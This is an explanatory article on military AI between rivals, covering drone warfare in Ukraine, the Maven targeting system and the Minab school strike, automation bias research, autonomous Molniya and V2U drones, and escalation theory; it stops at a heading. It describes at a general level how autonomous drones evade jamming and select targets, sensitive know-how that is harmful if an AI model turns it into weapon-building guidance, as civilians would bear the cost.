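# Military use of AI between rivals: attack, defence, arms races and escalation

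## What military AI is, and how wars escalate

Military AI is artificial intelligence used in the systems and operations of armed forces. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which watches over the law of war, includes in this autonomous weapons, software that supports military decisions, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis. Much of the worry about military AI concerns rivals who use it against each other, each adapting to the other's latest moves. The air war between Russia and Ukraine is a current example.

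In 2022 Russia began attacking Ukraine with Shaheds, cheap propeller-driven drones of Iranian design that fly at less than 200 km/h. Ukraine learned to shoot down around 90% of them, many with interceptor drones that typically cost under $2,000. Russia then made its drones faster. Reuters reported in September 2026 (*Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks*, The Straits Times) that, according to Ukrainian military data, Russia launched about 450 drones flying at 240 to 500 km/h in June and about 2,850 in August. The cheap interceptors could not catch these faster drones. When Ukraine's military tested a new generation of interceptors in early July, some crashed into fields and forests.

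Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones*, described the result as a contest over reaction time, in which AI can help. An interceptor slower than its target has to meet it head-on, which requires software that can precisely calculate the incoming drone's flight path. Ukrainian crews have made a few such hits, some with automated guidance and some with a human pilot. Another Ukrainian interceptor, the Zirka, carries a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, running a vision model that can spot a drone up to a kilometre away. The operator confirms the target, the software takes over the tracking, and the pilot adjusts the closing speed. El Español's *Zirka, el dron ucraniano con inteligencia artificial* (2026) described a Zirka destroying a Russian Geran-5 jet drone at about 3,500 metres. Russia is refining onboard systems that detect an approaching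 object and accelerate automatically. According to the analyst Rob Lee, quoted in UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), it also uses AI-equipped drones against Kyiv and Zaporizhzhia, though their target recognition still makes many errors.

Ukraine's General Staff now reports intercepting 77.4% of jet drones, compared with 50 to 60% in the summer, according to Muchitsch's *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons* (2026). *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) found a similar swing earlier in the year, when Ukrainian interceptors gained the upper hand in May and Russian launches fell, before jet drones arrived in June. AI accounts for only part of these changes, since jet engines, factory output and satellite links also matter. Ukraine's interception rate fell from 77% to about 74% over ten days in October, when restrictions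 on Starshield, an American military satellite service, disrupted its links, according to figures in Antena 3's *Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție* (2026). Officials think a human operator steered the jet drone that hit the office of Ukraine's security chief in September.

### Four uses of AI in war

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a possible target to striking it and checking the result. AI can do some of the work at every step, and it also has uses outside the kill chain.

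Militaries can use AI decision-support systems, software that sorts intelligence and proposes targets or actions for a person to approve or reject. Their advantage is speed. In its statement *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation*, the ICRC noted that such systems can combine vast amounts of data from many sources in seconds. But automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, can turn human approval into a formality, and the risk grows with the number of targets. Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, warned in Global Issues' *AI on track to 'crowd out' human decision-making in warfare* (2026) that AI already allows forces to engage an unprecedented number of targets each day.

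AI also guides weapons. It can keep a camera locked on something a person has chosen, as in the Zirka. An autonomous weapon goes further, selecting and attacking a target after launch with no further human decision. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026), an opinion piece, argued that Russia used such a weapon in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, when a drone with no link to its operator chose its own targets and killed three civilians.

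Attackers use AI to break into computer networks, and defenders use it to find the weaknesses first. The tool is often a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can answer questions or work as an AI agent, which pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses by AI companies indicating that groups associated with states already use AI tools to assist their cyber operations.

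Finally, AI advises commanders, and potentially the governments above them, on what an enemy is doing and how to respond. The software may closely resemble the kind that proposes targets, but while a bad target list can kill the wrong people, bad advice in a crisis can help start a war. Geiss said that AI is displacing human judgement in the nuclear domain too.

### Misuse, and the law of war

Misuse of military AI can mean using it in a way that breaks the law of war, or using it lawfully but in a way that raises the danger for everyone.

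The law of war, or international humanitarian law (IHL), binds all sides in a conflict whatever their reasons for fighting. Three of its rules matter most here, and the ICRC's *Main IHL rules governing hostilities* (2017) sets them out. Under the rule of distinction, a force may attack only combatants and military objectives, and never civilians, except while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality prohibits attacks likely to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage expected. Precautions require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target, and to choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm.

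These rules are easier to satisfy in some places than in others. The Zirka's vision model looks for attack drones thousands of metres up, where there are few civilians. A drone that looks for vehicles in a city has to distinguish a troop carrier from a delivery van, and somebody has to judge whether the likely harm to people nearby would make the strike excessive.

The clearest illustration of the lawful kind of danger comes from the Cold War. In the 1980s the political scientist Barry Posen asked what would happen if NATO and the Soviet bloc fought a conventional war in Europe. NATO would attack Soviet air-defence radars and, in the Arctic, Soviet missile submarines. Both are military objectives, but the radars were also part of Moscow's early warning system, and the submarines were part of its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear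 attack. Posen feared that Soviet leaders, seeing both weaken, might use their nuclear weapons before they lost them. An AI system that tracked submarines well could cause the same alarm without breaking any of the three rules.

The legal limits on autonomous weapons are disputed. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the ICRC accepted that forces already use such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where no civilians are present and often under human supervision. It objects to loosening those limits. It argues that AI makes users more likely to fail to understand, predict or control what a weapon does, and that a weapon they cannot control is indiscriminate and so unlawful. Promoters answer that only a weapon that can search for targets itself will work where jamming has cut the link to the operator. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General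 and the ICRC's president called for a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026), they noted that even arms manufacturers want clearer law. Governments and companies use words such as "autonomy" and "safety" very differently, so Geiss's institute plans a lexicon. A treaty on autonomous weapons might settle much of the legal question, but it would not remove most of the kind of danger Posen describes.

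### Deterrence and three kinds of escalation

Deterrence means convincing an adversary that acting will leave it worse off than holding back. A state can do this by threatening punishment or by making the act look unlikely to succeed, which is called denial. Deterrence limited American bombing in the Vietnam War, for example. The United States put many restrictions on its bombing of the North, above all because it feared that China or the Soviet Union would intervene.

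Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant, according to *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by the think tank RAND for the US Air Force. Thresholds are a matter of perception, so two sides can disagree about whether a conflict has escalated. Late in NATO's 1995 air campaign in Bosnia, for example, planners used cruise missiles against an air-defence site purely because the missiles suited the job, but Serbian leaders saw this as a major escalation.

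Escalation is deliberate when the side that escalates intends it. In the First World War, for example, Germany began unrestricted submarine warfare to strangle the British war economy, knowing that it was breaking a limit. The gamble failed and drew the United States into the war far sooner than Germany had expected.

Escalation is inadvertent when one side acts deliberately but does not realise that it is crossing a line that matters to the other. In late 1950 UN forces drove into North Korea after expelling the invaders from the South. The US government had considered the possibility that China would intervene and dismissed it. China had tried to signal that it would fight, but did so too subtly and did not realise that the message had not got through. Historians long thought that China's threshold was the Yalu, the river on its border, but Chinese records now suggest that it was the 38th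 parallel, much further south.

Escalation is accidental when nobody intended the act that caused it. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

The remedies differ, and they can work against each other. Threats may stop a government that is considering escalation, but not one that does not know it is about to escalate. That government needs information its rival may be unwilling to give. Soviet leaders, for example, could hardly have announced that their nuclear forces were vulnerable. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment and careful procedures. RAND warned that measures to deter an enemy can make accidents more likely, while measures to reassure it can look like reluctance to fight. Its analysts also distrusted the common comparison of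 escalation to a ladder (the strategist Herman Kahn drew one with 44 rungs), because nobody climbs a ladder by accident. They preferred to compare it to a treacherous mountainside with the worst outcome at the bottom.

### The security dilemma and arms races

Rivals can also grow more dangerous to each other long before any crisis. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of why. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states seldom have such a harmless option. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also seize German colonies and cut off German trade. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain correctly saw it as a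 threat but tended to overlook how threatening the British fleet looked to Germany.

An arms race is a build-up in which each side arms because the other does. Jervis quoted a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, Britain would gain if only it built, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money and end up where they had started. The memorandum favoured building and did not mention the possibility that neither side would build.

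Jervis argues that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two things. One is whether a state can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI may make this difficult, since a vision model that picks out drones for an interceptor and one that picks out trucks for an attack may differ in little besides their training images. The other is the offence–defence balance, which compares what an attacker must spend to succeed with what a defender must spend to stop it. If defence is cheaper, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race settles down. If attack is cheaper, both sides have reason to buy offensive forces and to use them early.

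### Crisis stability

Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. In 1914, Europe had crisis stability at sea but not on land. The armies on both sides believed that whoever moved first could advance far enough to disrupt the other's mobilisation, and each knew that the other believed it. At sea, submarines, mines and coastal fortifications made an early attack on an enemy's ports hopeless, so the navies prepared to defend themselves.

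A state makes a pre-emptive attack when it strikes because an attack on it seems imminent, and a preventive attack when it strikes because it expects its rival to be stronger later. Bismarck compared preventive attack to "suicide from fear of death". The armies of 1914 felt pressure to pre-empt. The pressure to attack preventively grows with the size of the lead a state fears its rival will gain. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others.

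The generals of 1914 wrongly believed that attackers had the advantage. Trenches and machine guns overwhelmingly favoured the defence, and Jervis argued that if both sides had known this, they would have rushed for their own trenches instead of attacking. Governments' beliefs about a new weapon can therefore matter as much as its effects, and little is settled yet about how AI affects the balance between attack and defence.

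### From new weapons to hunger

Together, these ideas describe how military AI could contribute to a catastrophe. New uses of AI change the cost of attack and defence. That change, or the fear of it, starts an arms race in which rivals field systems sooner than they otherwise would. Crises then move faster, and leaders are less sure of what they are seeing. One of those crises grows into a large war. Many of the deaths would be indirect, caused by hunger, disease (including epidemics) and lost services rather than violence.

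Every link can fail, and each needs its own evidence. AI may help defenders as much as attackers, as Ukraine's recovering interception rate suggests it might. Rivals may choose not to race if defence is cheap, or they may agree on limits. The link from a tense crisis to war faces a more general objection. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, an essay on the MIT website, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts in history broke out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a strong objection to the idea of machines starting a war on their own, but a weaker one to the Korean pattern, in which leaders authorised every step and one side misread what its own steps meant to the other. If AI makes large wars more likely, it may do so mainly by hurrying or misinforming the people who decide. The last link depends least on AI, because fighting that destroys harvests, ports and hospitals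 brings hunger and disease whatever guided the weapons.

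## AI that proposes targets

One of the best-documented AI decision-support systems is the American Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 so that software could search drone footage its analysts had no time to watch. Google was the first technology partner, but it left in 2018 after protests, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes two parts of the system. Computer-vision models, trained on vast amounts of drone and satellite imagery, pick out objects such as vehicles. A single display then combines many feeds for the people planning strikes.

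Maven now combines more than 150 data inputs. In 2026 the deputy secretary of defense told Pentagon leaders that it would become a permanent programme across the US military, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026). Maven proposes targets but does not strike them, so the UN talks on autonomous weapons do not cover it.

### From sensor to strike

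Suppose an army is looking for mobile missile launchers. Drones, satellites, radar and intercepted phone calls supply data, and older databases add what analysts have already recorded about the area. Fusion software then has to work out whether, for example, a photograph of a truck, a radar track from an hour earlier and a phone call from the same valley all relate to the same vehicle. A wrong match can produce a target that does not exist, even when each piece of data is accurate.

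Bad data can also come from outside sources. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* describes how the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system, using signals intelligence and public data, led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Commercial and public sources make these systems more useful but also give an enemy more places to plant false information.

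The next step is detection, in which a vision model gives each object a score and flags everything above a threshold. If the province holds 10 launchers and 5,000 ordinary trucks, a model that flags 90% of the launchers and only 1% of the trucks will flag 9 launchers and 50 trucks. More than five in six of those flags are wrong, even though the model classifies about 99% of all vehicles correctly. Real models have done much worse. The first generation of Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%, according to figures from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* cited in Bot Mutiny.

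A correct detection can also mislead, because software can find a vehicle without identifying who is in it. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said the vehicle was carrying three farm workers home from an olive press. Two of them died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review (Shabibi 2026, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*).

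The system then ranks the candidates by how much attacking each one would serve the aims of the operation. The rank depends on the candidate's label, so a wrongly labelled candidate ranks as high as it would if the label were right.

The proposed target then goes to human review, which has traditionally involved intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (who match weapons to targets), lawyers and commanders. Most of them answer questions that assume the label is correct. A lawyer considers whether an enemy naval base is a lawful target, and a targeteer considers which missile will destroy it. Unless someone has the job of checking whether the place is a naval base at all, the five approvals may include only one real check.

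After the strike, damage assessment compares new images with old ones. This is a good way to tell whether a building has collapsed, but a poor way to tell what it was. A targeting mistake that nobody has caught by then may be recorded as a success, unless somebody on the ground reports the dead and the military believes them.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli attack on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the deaths at 168, and there is no final count. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which relies on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation.

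The mistake began years before the strike. The school building once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force. A wall appeared between the school and the compound at some point from 2013 to 2016, according to Amnesty International satellite analysis cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

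In 2019 an American analyst noted the changes to the building in a digital intelligence tool, but that tool had no link to the official database from which the United States develops its targets. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, and nobody corrected its entry. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) explains that such entries survive because the database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in updates. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office found it "unable to meet current needs", and its more automated replacement is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s some entries for Syria turned out to be 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, updating the critical targets there took more than a year.

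In late February 2026, planners had days to prepare an opening assault on Iran. The Trump administration wanted to paralyse the country's military before it could respond, and the Guard's navy was a high priority for US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the region. Staff entered the Minab site, still labelled as a Guard facility, into Maven with the other candidate targets, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing target lists took staff hours in past conflicts, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours.

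Some Centcom personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Confidence in the military label stayed high at every stage of human review, according to The New Indian Express. The reviewers were relying on the software to catch errors in the same record it used as input.

The Pentagon built up civilian-harm teams after a drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed 10 civilians in a case of mistaken identity. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut these teams by roughly 90%, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site, which officials blamed on both the cuts and a decision to keep the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory. Turse (2026) reported in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that a separate Pentagon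 centre for protecting civilians shrank from 40 staff to nine. Its remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab.

It is uncertain whether a full team would have caught the mistake. Its checks included mapping the civilian surroundings and assessing whether non-combatants were present, and these would probably have raised a question at a school that was operating openly. American doctrine also offers target vetting, an "optional process" in which officials look at new imagery and at any disagreement about what a site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping vetting for the opening day of a campaign would be "unthinkable".

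Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. That may well be right contractually, but after the strike Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught some inconsistencies. So it was possible to build the check that Centcom staff wrongly thought they had.

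In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) lists two cases, the strike on the school in Minab and a strike on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd that killed 22 civilians. The experts concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, and was not hit by a stray missile or by spillover from an attack on the base next door. They also found that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target, a precaution the law of war requires, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The findings are not legally binding. The White House called the Human Rights Council's work "unserious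 nonsense", and the State Department gave the report no credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Centcom denies responsibility for Lamerd.

The Pentagon has not published its own report, although officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months. The public knows of its contents only through anonymous sources who said they could share only part. The accounts establish that Maven recommended the site, but the largest gap is whether a slower, manual process would have left it off the list. A manual process might have made the same mistake. In May 1999, without AI, American planners mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to prevent such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. An American bomber destroyed the embassy, killing three people. Minab differs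 in its pace, since the same kind of outdated entry went through alongside a thousand others in the time it once took to prepare far fewer.

### How much checking can a person do?

Minab involved a record that almost everybody trusted, whereas earlier reporting from Israel described reviewers who allegedly knew that the software was often wrong and approved its output anyway. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine published interviews by Yuval Abraham with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. They said the military knew it was wrong about 10% of the time, which would mean up to 3,700 people marked by mistake. They also said reviewers often spent around 20 seconds on each name, mainly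 to confirm that the target was a man.

Israel's military denied this, saying that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts examined each target independently. Other reporting has supported parts of the officers' account. That same month, The Guardian reported on a 2023 lecture in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning to find unknown Hamas members by their resemblance to known ones. In December 2024, The New York Times found that an order at the start of the war had let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, and the military acknowledged that it had changed its rules. The figures of 20 seconds and a 10% error rate, however, come from the officers' testimony.

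In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own side or to an adversary. Some participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation was described as coming from either a human analyst or an AI system, with varying levels of competence. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short training course could move an officer from healthy suspicion into the range where over-reliance is worst.

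Those participants were members of the public looking at aircraft, with no lives at stake. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, came closer to a targeting decision. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, decided which one to treat as a target, and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their decision in most cases, and their accuracy fell from around 70% to around 50%. They were still civilians in a simulation, and professionals may be better at resisting bad advice. But professionals also work long shifts with superiors waiting for target lists, which may make them more likely to defer to the machine.

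Review time is easier to calculate than bias. The table shows how much work it takes to review 1,000 targets if one person checks each target and reviewers work eight hours a day.

| Time per target | Total work | Reviewers needed to finish in one day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 21 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 hours | 250 |

At two hours per target, Centcom's one remaining civilian-harm specialist would need 250 working days to review the first-day targets. The original team of ten would have needed 25, so even they would have had to choose which targets to examine closely. A military that finds targets in minutes has to hire enough reviewers to keep up, accept shallower checks or strike less.

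If 5% of the approved targets are errors, 1,000 strikes include 50 wrong ones. Three further checks that each catch half of the remaining errors would reduce that to about 6, but only if the checks draw on different information. If all three reviewers rely on the same outdated entry in the official record, they may catch none of the errors. One reviewer with a recent photograph can catch more than all three.

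If a military uses AI to strike more targets in the same time, it will make more mistakes unless its error rate falls. At a 5% error rate, 100 strikes produce five mistakes. To strike 1,000 targets with only five mistakes, the military would have to cut its error rate to 0.5%.

### Could AI targeting spare civilians?

There is a serious case that AI could help protect civilians by checking target databases for errors. Software can reread every entry overnight, which no team of analysts will ever do. An automated comparison with public sites such as Google Maps might have flagged the Minab school for a person to look at. Such checks address the weakness that the school strike exposed, and the Pentagon introduced a similar effort in June 2026. A Palantir spokesperson went further and called Maven's technology "critical to" the protection of civilians. The public evidence for that is thin. It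 consists of an unnamed person's remark that the new checks have caught some anomalies, with no figure for how many they caught or missed.

The best available figures suggest the opposite, though only weakly. Maven arrived in December 2017 at an airbase in Somalia, where US special forces were fighting the armed group al-Shabaab. Airwars has tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007. Bot Mutiny reports Airwars figures, taken from Shabibi's article in The Intercept, that compare the two years before Maven with the two years after.

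| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the greater number of strikes. Had strikes remained as deadly as before, 153 of them would have killed about 60 civilians, so roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from more strikes and 19 from deadlier ones. The evidence that strikes became deadlier is weak. One strike in seven out of 64 is about nine strikes, and one in five out of 153 is about 31, so chance alone could explain the difference. The evidence for the effect of more strikes is stronger, and Maven's purpose was to find more targets faster.

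But the rules changed as well. Early in 2017 President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then American forces needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Afterwards they could attack anyone they deemed a member of al-Shabaab, including people who posed no threat to the United States, and fewer agencies had to vet an attack, according to The Nation's *Death From Above*. Officers lower in the chain of command could approve strikes. These changes would raise the number of strikes and the risk of each one even without AI. The new rules also took effect some months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes strikes under both sets of rules. Monthly counts would separate the effects of the two changes better than two-year totals.

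Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the Somali figures, which make it hard to claim that Maven protected civilians but cannot establish that it killed them.

Better data could settle much of this. For each strike, a military would need to record whether software proposed or ranked the target, what evidence it displayed, how long each reviewer spent and what the strike actually hit. Analysts could then compare strikes with and without AI under the same rules of engagement, ideally during a rollout in which some units receive the system months before others. They should count total civilian deaths as well as deaths per strike, because a system that halves deaths per strike but triples the number of strikes kills 50% more civilians. A military could also run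 its software over old target lists that contain known mistakes, such as Minab with its 2019 imagery, and publish how many mistakes it catches and how many valid targets it wrongly flags. This test would be cheaper and put nobody at risk.

Hehir (2026) notes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that when the Pentagon came under pressure over civilian deaths from reportedly AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Yet in February 2024 Centcom's chief technology officer had said that Maven's algorithms helped identify the targets of strikes on more than 85 sites in Iraq and Syria.

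Casualty figures are no more reliable. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties in over a decade of strikes in Somalia, although its internal documents for the first half of 2019 listed seven reports of attacks that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. In its latest annual report to Congress, the Pentagon acknowledged that three strikes in Yemen in April 2025 killed more than 150 civilians, and said 18 other incidents were still under investigation, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026). Minab should appear in next year's report. The Pentagon's civilian-protection centre has scrapped its database of civilian-harm records and is developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

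## Weapons that choose targets without an operator

Several people approved the target at Minab before the missiles were launched. In some drone strikes, a person now picks only a general area, and software picks the object to hit. Most of these drones are small and cheap. Most of the evidence about them comes from Ukraine, where radio jamming has pushed both armies towards them.

### From remote control to target selection

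The standard attack drone at the front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter with an explosive charge. Its pilot watches the camera feed through goggles and steers the drone into the target. The drone needs one radio link for commands and another for video, and an enemy can jam either with radio noise. The links are weakest in the last seconds, when the drone flies low, behind trees or buildings, towards a vehicle that may carry its own jammer. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew with a Ukrainian FPV team in late 2024 and early 2025, wrote that he left "a bit disillusioned". *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) quotes him and says his view was right at the time.

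Terminal guidance removes the need for a link in that last stretch. The pilot flies the drone to the area and marks a target on the screen, and the software keeps that part of the image centred and steers towards it. If the signal drops after that, the attack continues. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes how this works on the Molniya, a Russian fixed-wing drone made of foam and plywood. The software follows whatever stands out by contrast and movement, which needs little computing power, but it cannot tell a tank from a van. A similar Ukrainian module costs $50 to $100, less than a tenth of the price of a typical FPV drone, according to RBC-Ukraine (2025), citing the manufacturer.

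Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, but the cable adds weight and shortens the flight. Terminal guidance avoids this loss of range, though the drone still has to reach the area. Drones on longer flights usually navigate by satellite signals, which an enemy can also jam or fake. With terrain matching, the drone's computer instead works out its position by comparing the roads, rivers and contours below with stored satellite images, as Euromaidan Press describes. Cruise missiles have used versions of this method for decades.

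The last step is target selection, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon. Its onboard vision model scores objects as Maven's models do, and the drone attacks one that scores high enough in a category the model was trained on, such as vehicles or fuel tanks.

| Step | What a person does | What the drone does alone | What jamming can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | Steers and picks the target | Nothing | The whole attack |
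| Terminal guidance | Steers to the area and picks the target | Follows the target to impact | The flight before the target is marked |
| Terrain matching | Sets the route | Finds its own position | The video link, if a person still picks the target |
| Target selection | Picks the area and the categories | Picks the object and attacks it | Nothing, as there is no link |

Wreckage of Russia's V2U drone shows this change happening within a few months. Bondar reports that the V2Us Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, which suggests that operators could still reach them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem. They ran YOLOv5, a freely available object-detection network, on a small Nvidia computer, and used a laser altimeter to fly low without satellite signals.

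A drone that sends no signals is also harder to notice, because many Ukrainian warning devices detect drones by their signals. Shortly before the strike described below, Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic-warfare expert who advises the Ukrainian government, announced that a Molniya with a camera and a computer but no control antenna had hit a Ukrainian installation. He warned that drone detectors no longer keep people safe, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. In September he said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in AI-driven drones. He expects jamming to cover all of Russia eventually, which would force Ukraine's long-range drones to fly without satellite navigation too, as Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reported.

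### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian operators launched about six Molniya drones towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine. One failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August, and several outlets reported its findings, including Tom's Hardware in *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* and The Insider in *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

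The investigation relied on Ukrainian air-defence officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. The drones had cameras but no antennas for receiving an operator's commands, and none of them transmitted radio signals. They carried a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer. It was not encrypted, so the investigators could open the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and the code listing the kinds of object it was trained to attack, which reportedly included propane tanks. The investigators concluded that people had chosen the petrol station and left the software to choose the exact point of impact.

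The physical evidence that nobody was steering is strong. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that the newspaper's journalists saw two intact or nearly intact drones of this type and photographed the Nvidia module in each, and The Insider adds that Nvidia confirmed the modules' identity from the photographs. But the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and the account of it comes from Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia and wants tighter controls on chips. An earlier report named a different computer, the FlyCore FC-202, in a recovered Molniya (Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice*), though Russia may fit more than one type.

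The missing antenna alone does not show that software chose the target, because a petrol station does not move and a drone could hit one by flying to a stored position without recognising anything. Telling the two apart requires examining the code, which only Ukrainian experts have described. The drone almost certainly flew without a pilot. It probably also selected its own target, but the evidence for that is less independent.

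The victims died because the drone hit a building, not because the software mistook them for propane tanks. A pilot with a working video link might have seen the wall, but a human decided to attack a petrol station in a city.

Kateryna Bondar told The New York Times that this was the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. The claim covers only deaths, since similar drones had probably injured people before. In the week to 4 May, Russia made 15 drone attacks on 11 petrol stations in Kharkiv, and the mayor said that Russia used V2U drones, which identify such sites with AI (Gwara Media's *Russia attacks 11 gas stations in Kharkiv over week, mayor says* (2026)). RBC-Ukraine's *Russia heavily strikes gas stations in Ukraine* (2026) reported that one round of those strikes injured two men.

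The Nvidia module is a civilian computer for robots that costs a few hundred dollars and that hobbyists can order online, so export controls designed for rare military parts work badly on it. Nvidia denies selling it in Russia but says that resellers stock it widely and that it cannot trace each one. Ukrainian intelligence found the same module in a Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Its markings date it to March 2025, well after Western countries had restricted such exports. Of the 705 AI-related components from Russian drones counted in Bondar's report, companies based in the United States made more than half, including 57% of the processors, while Chinese companies made less than 9%.

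### Earlier claims from Libya and Bakhmut

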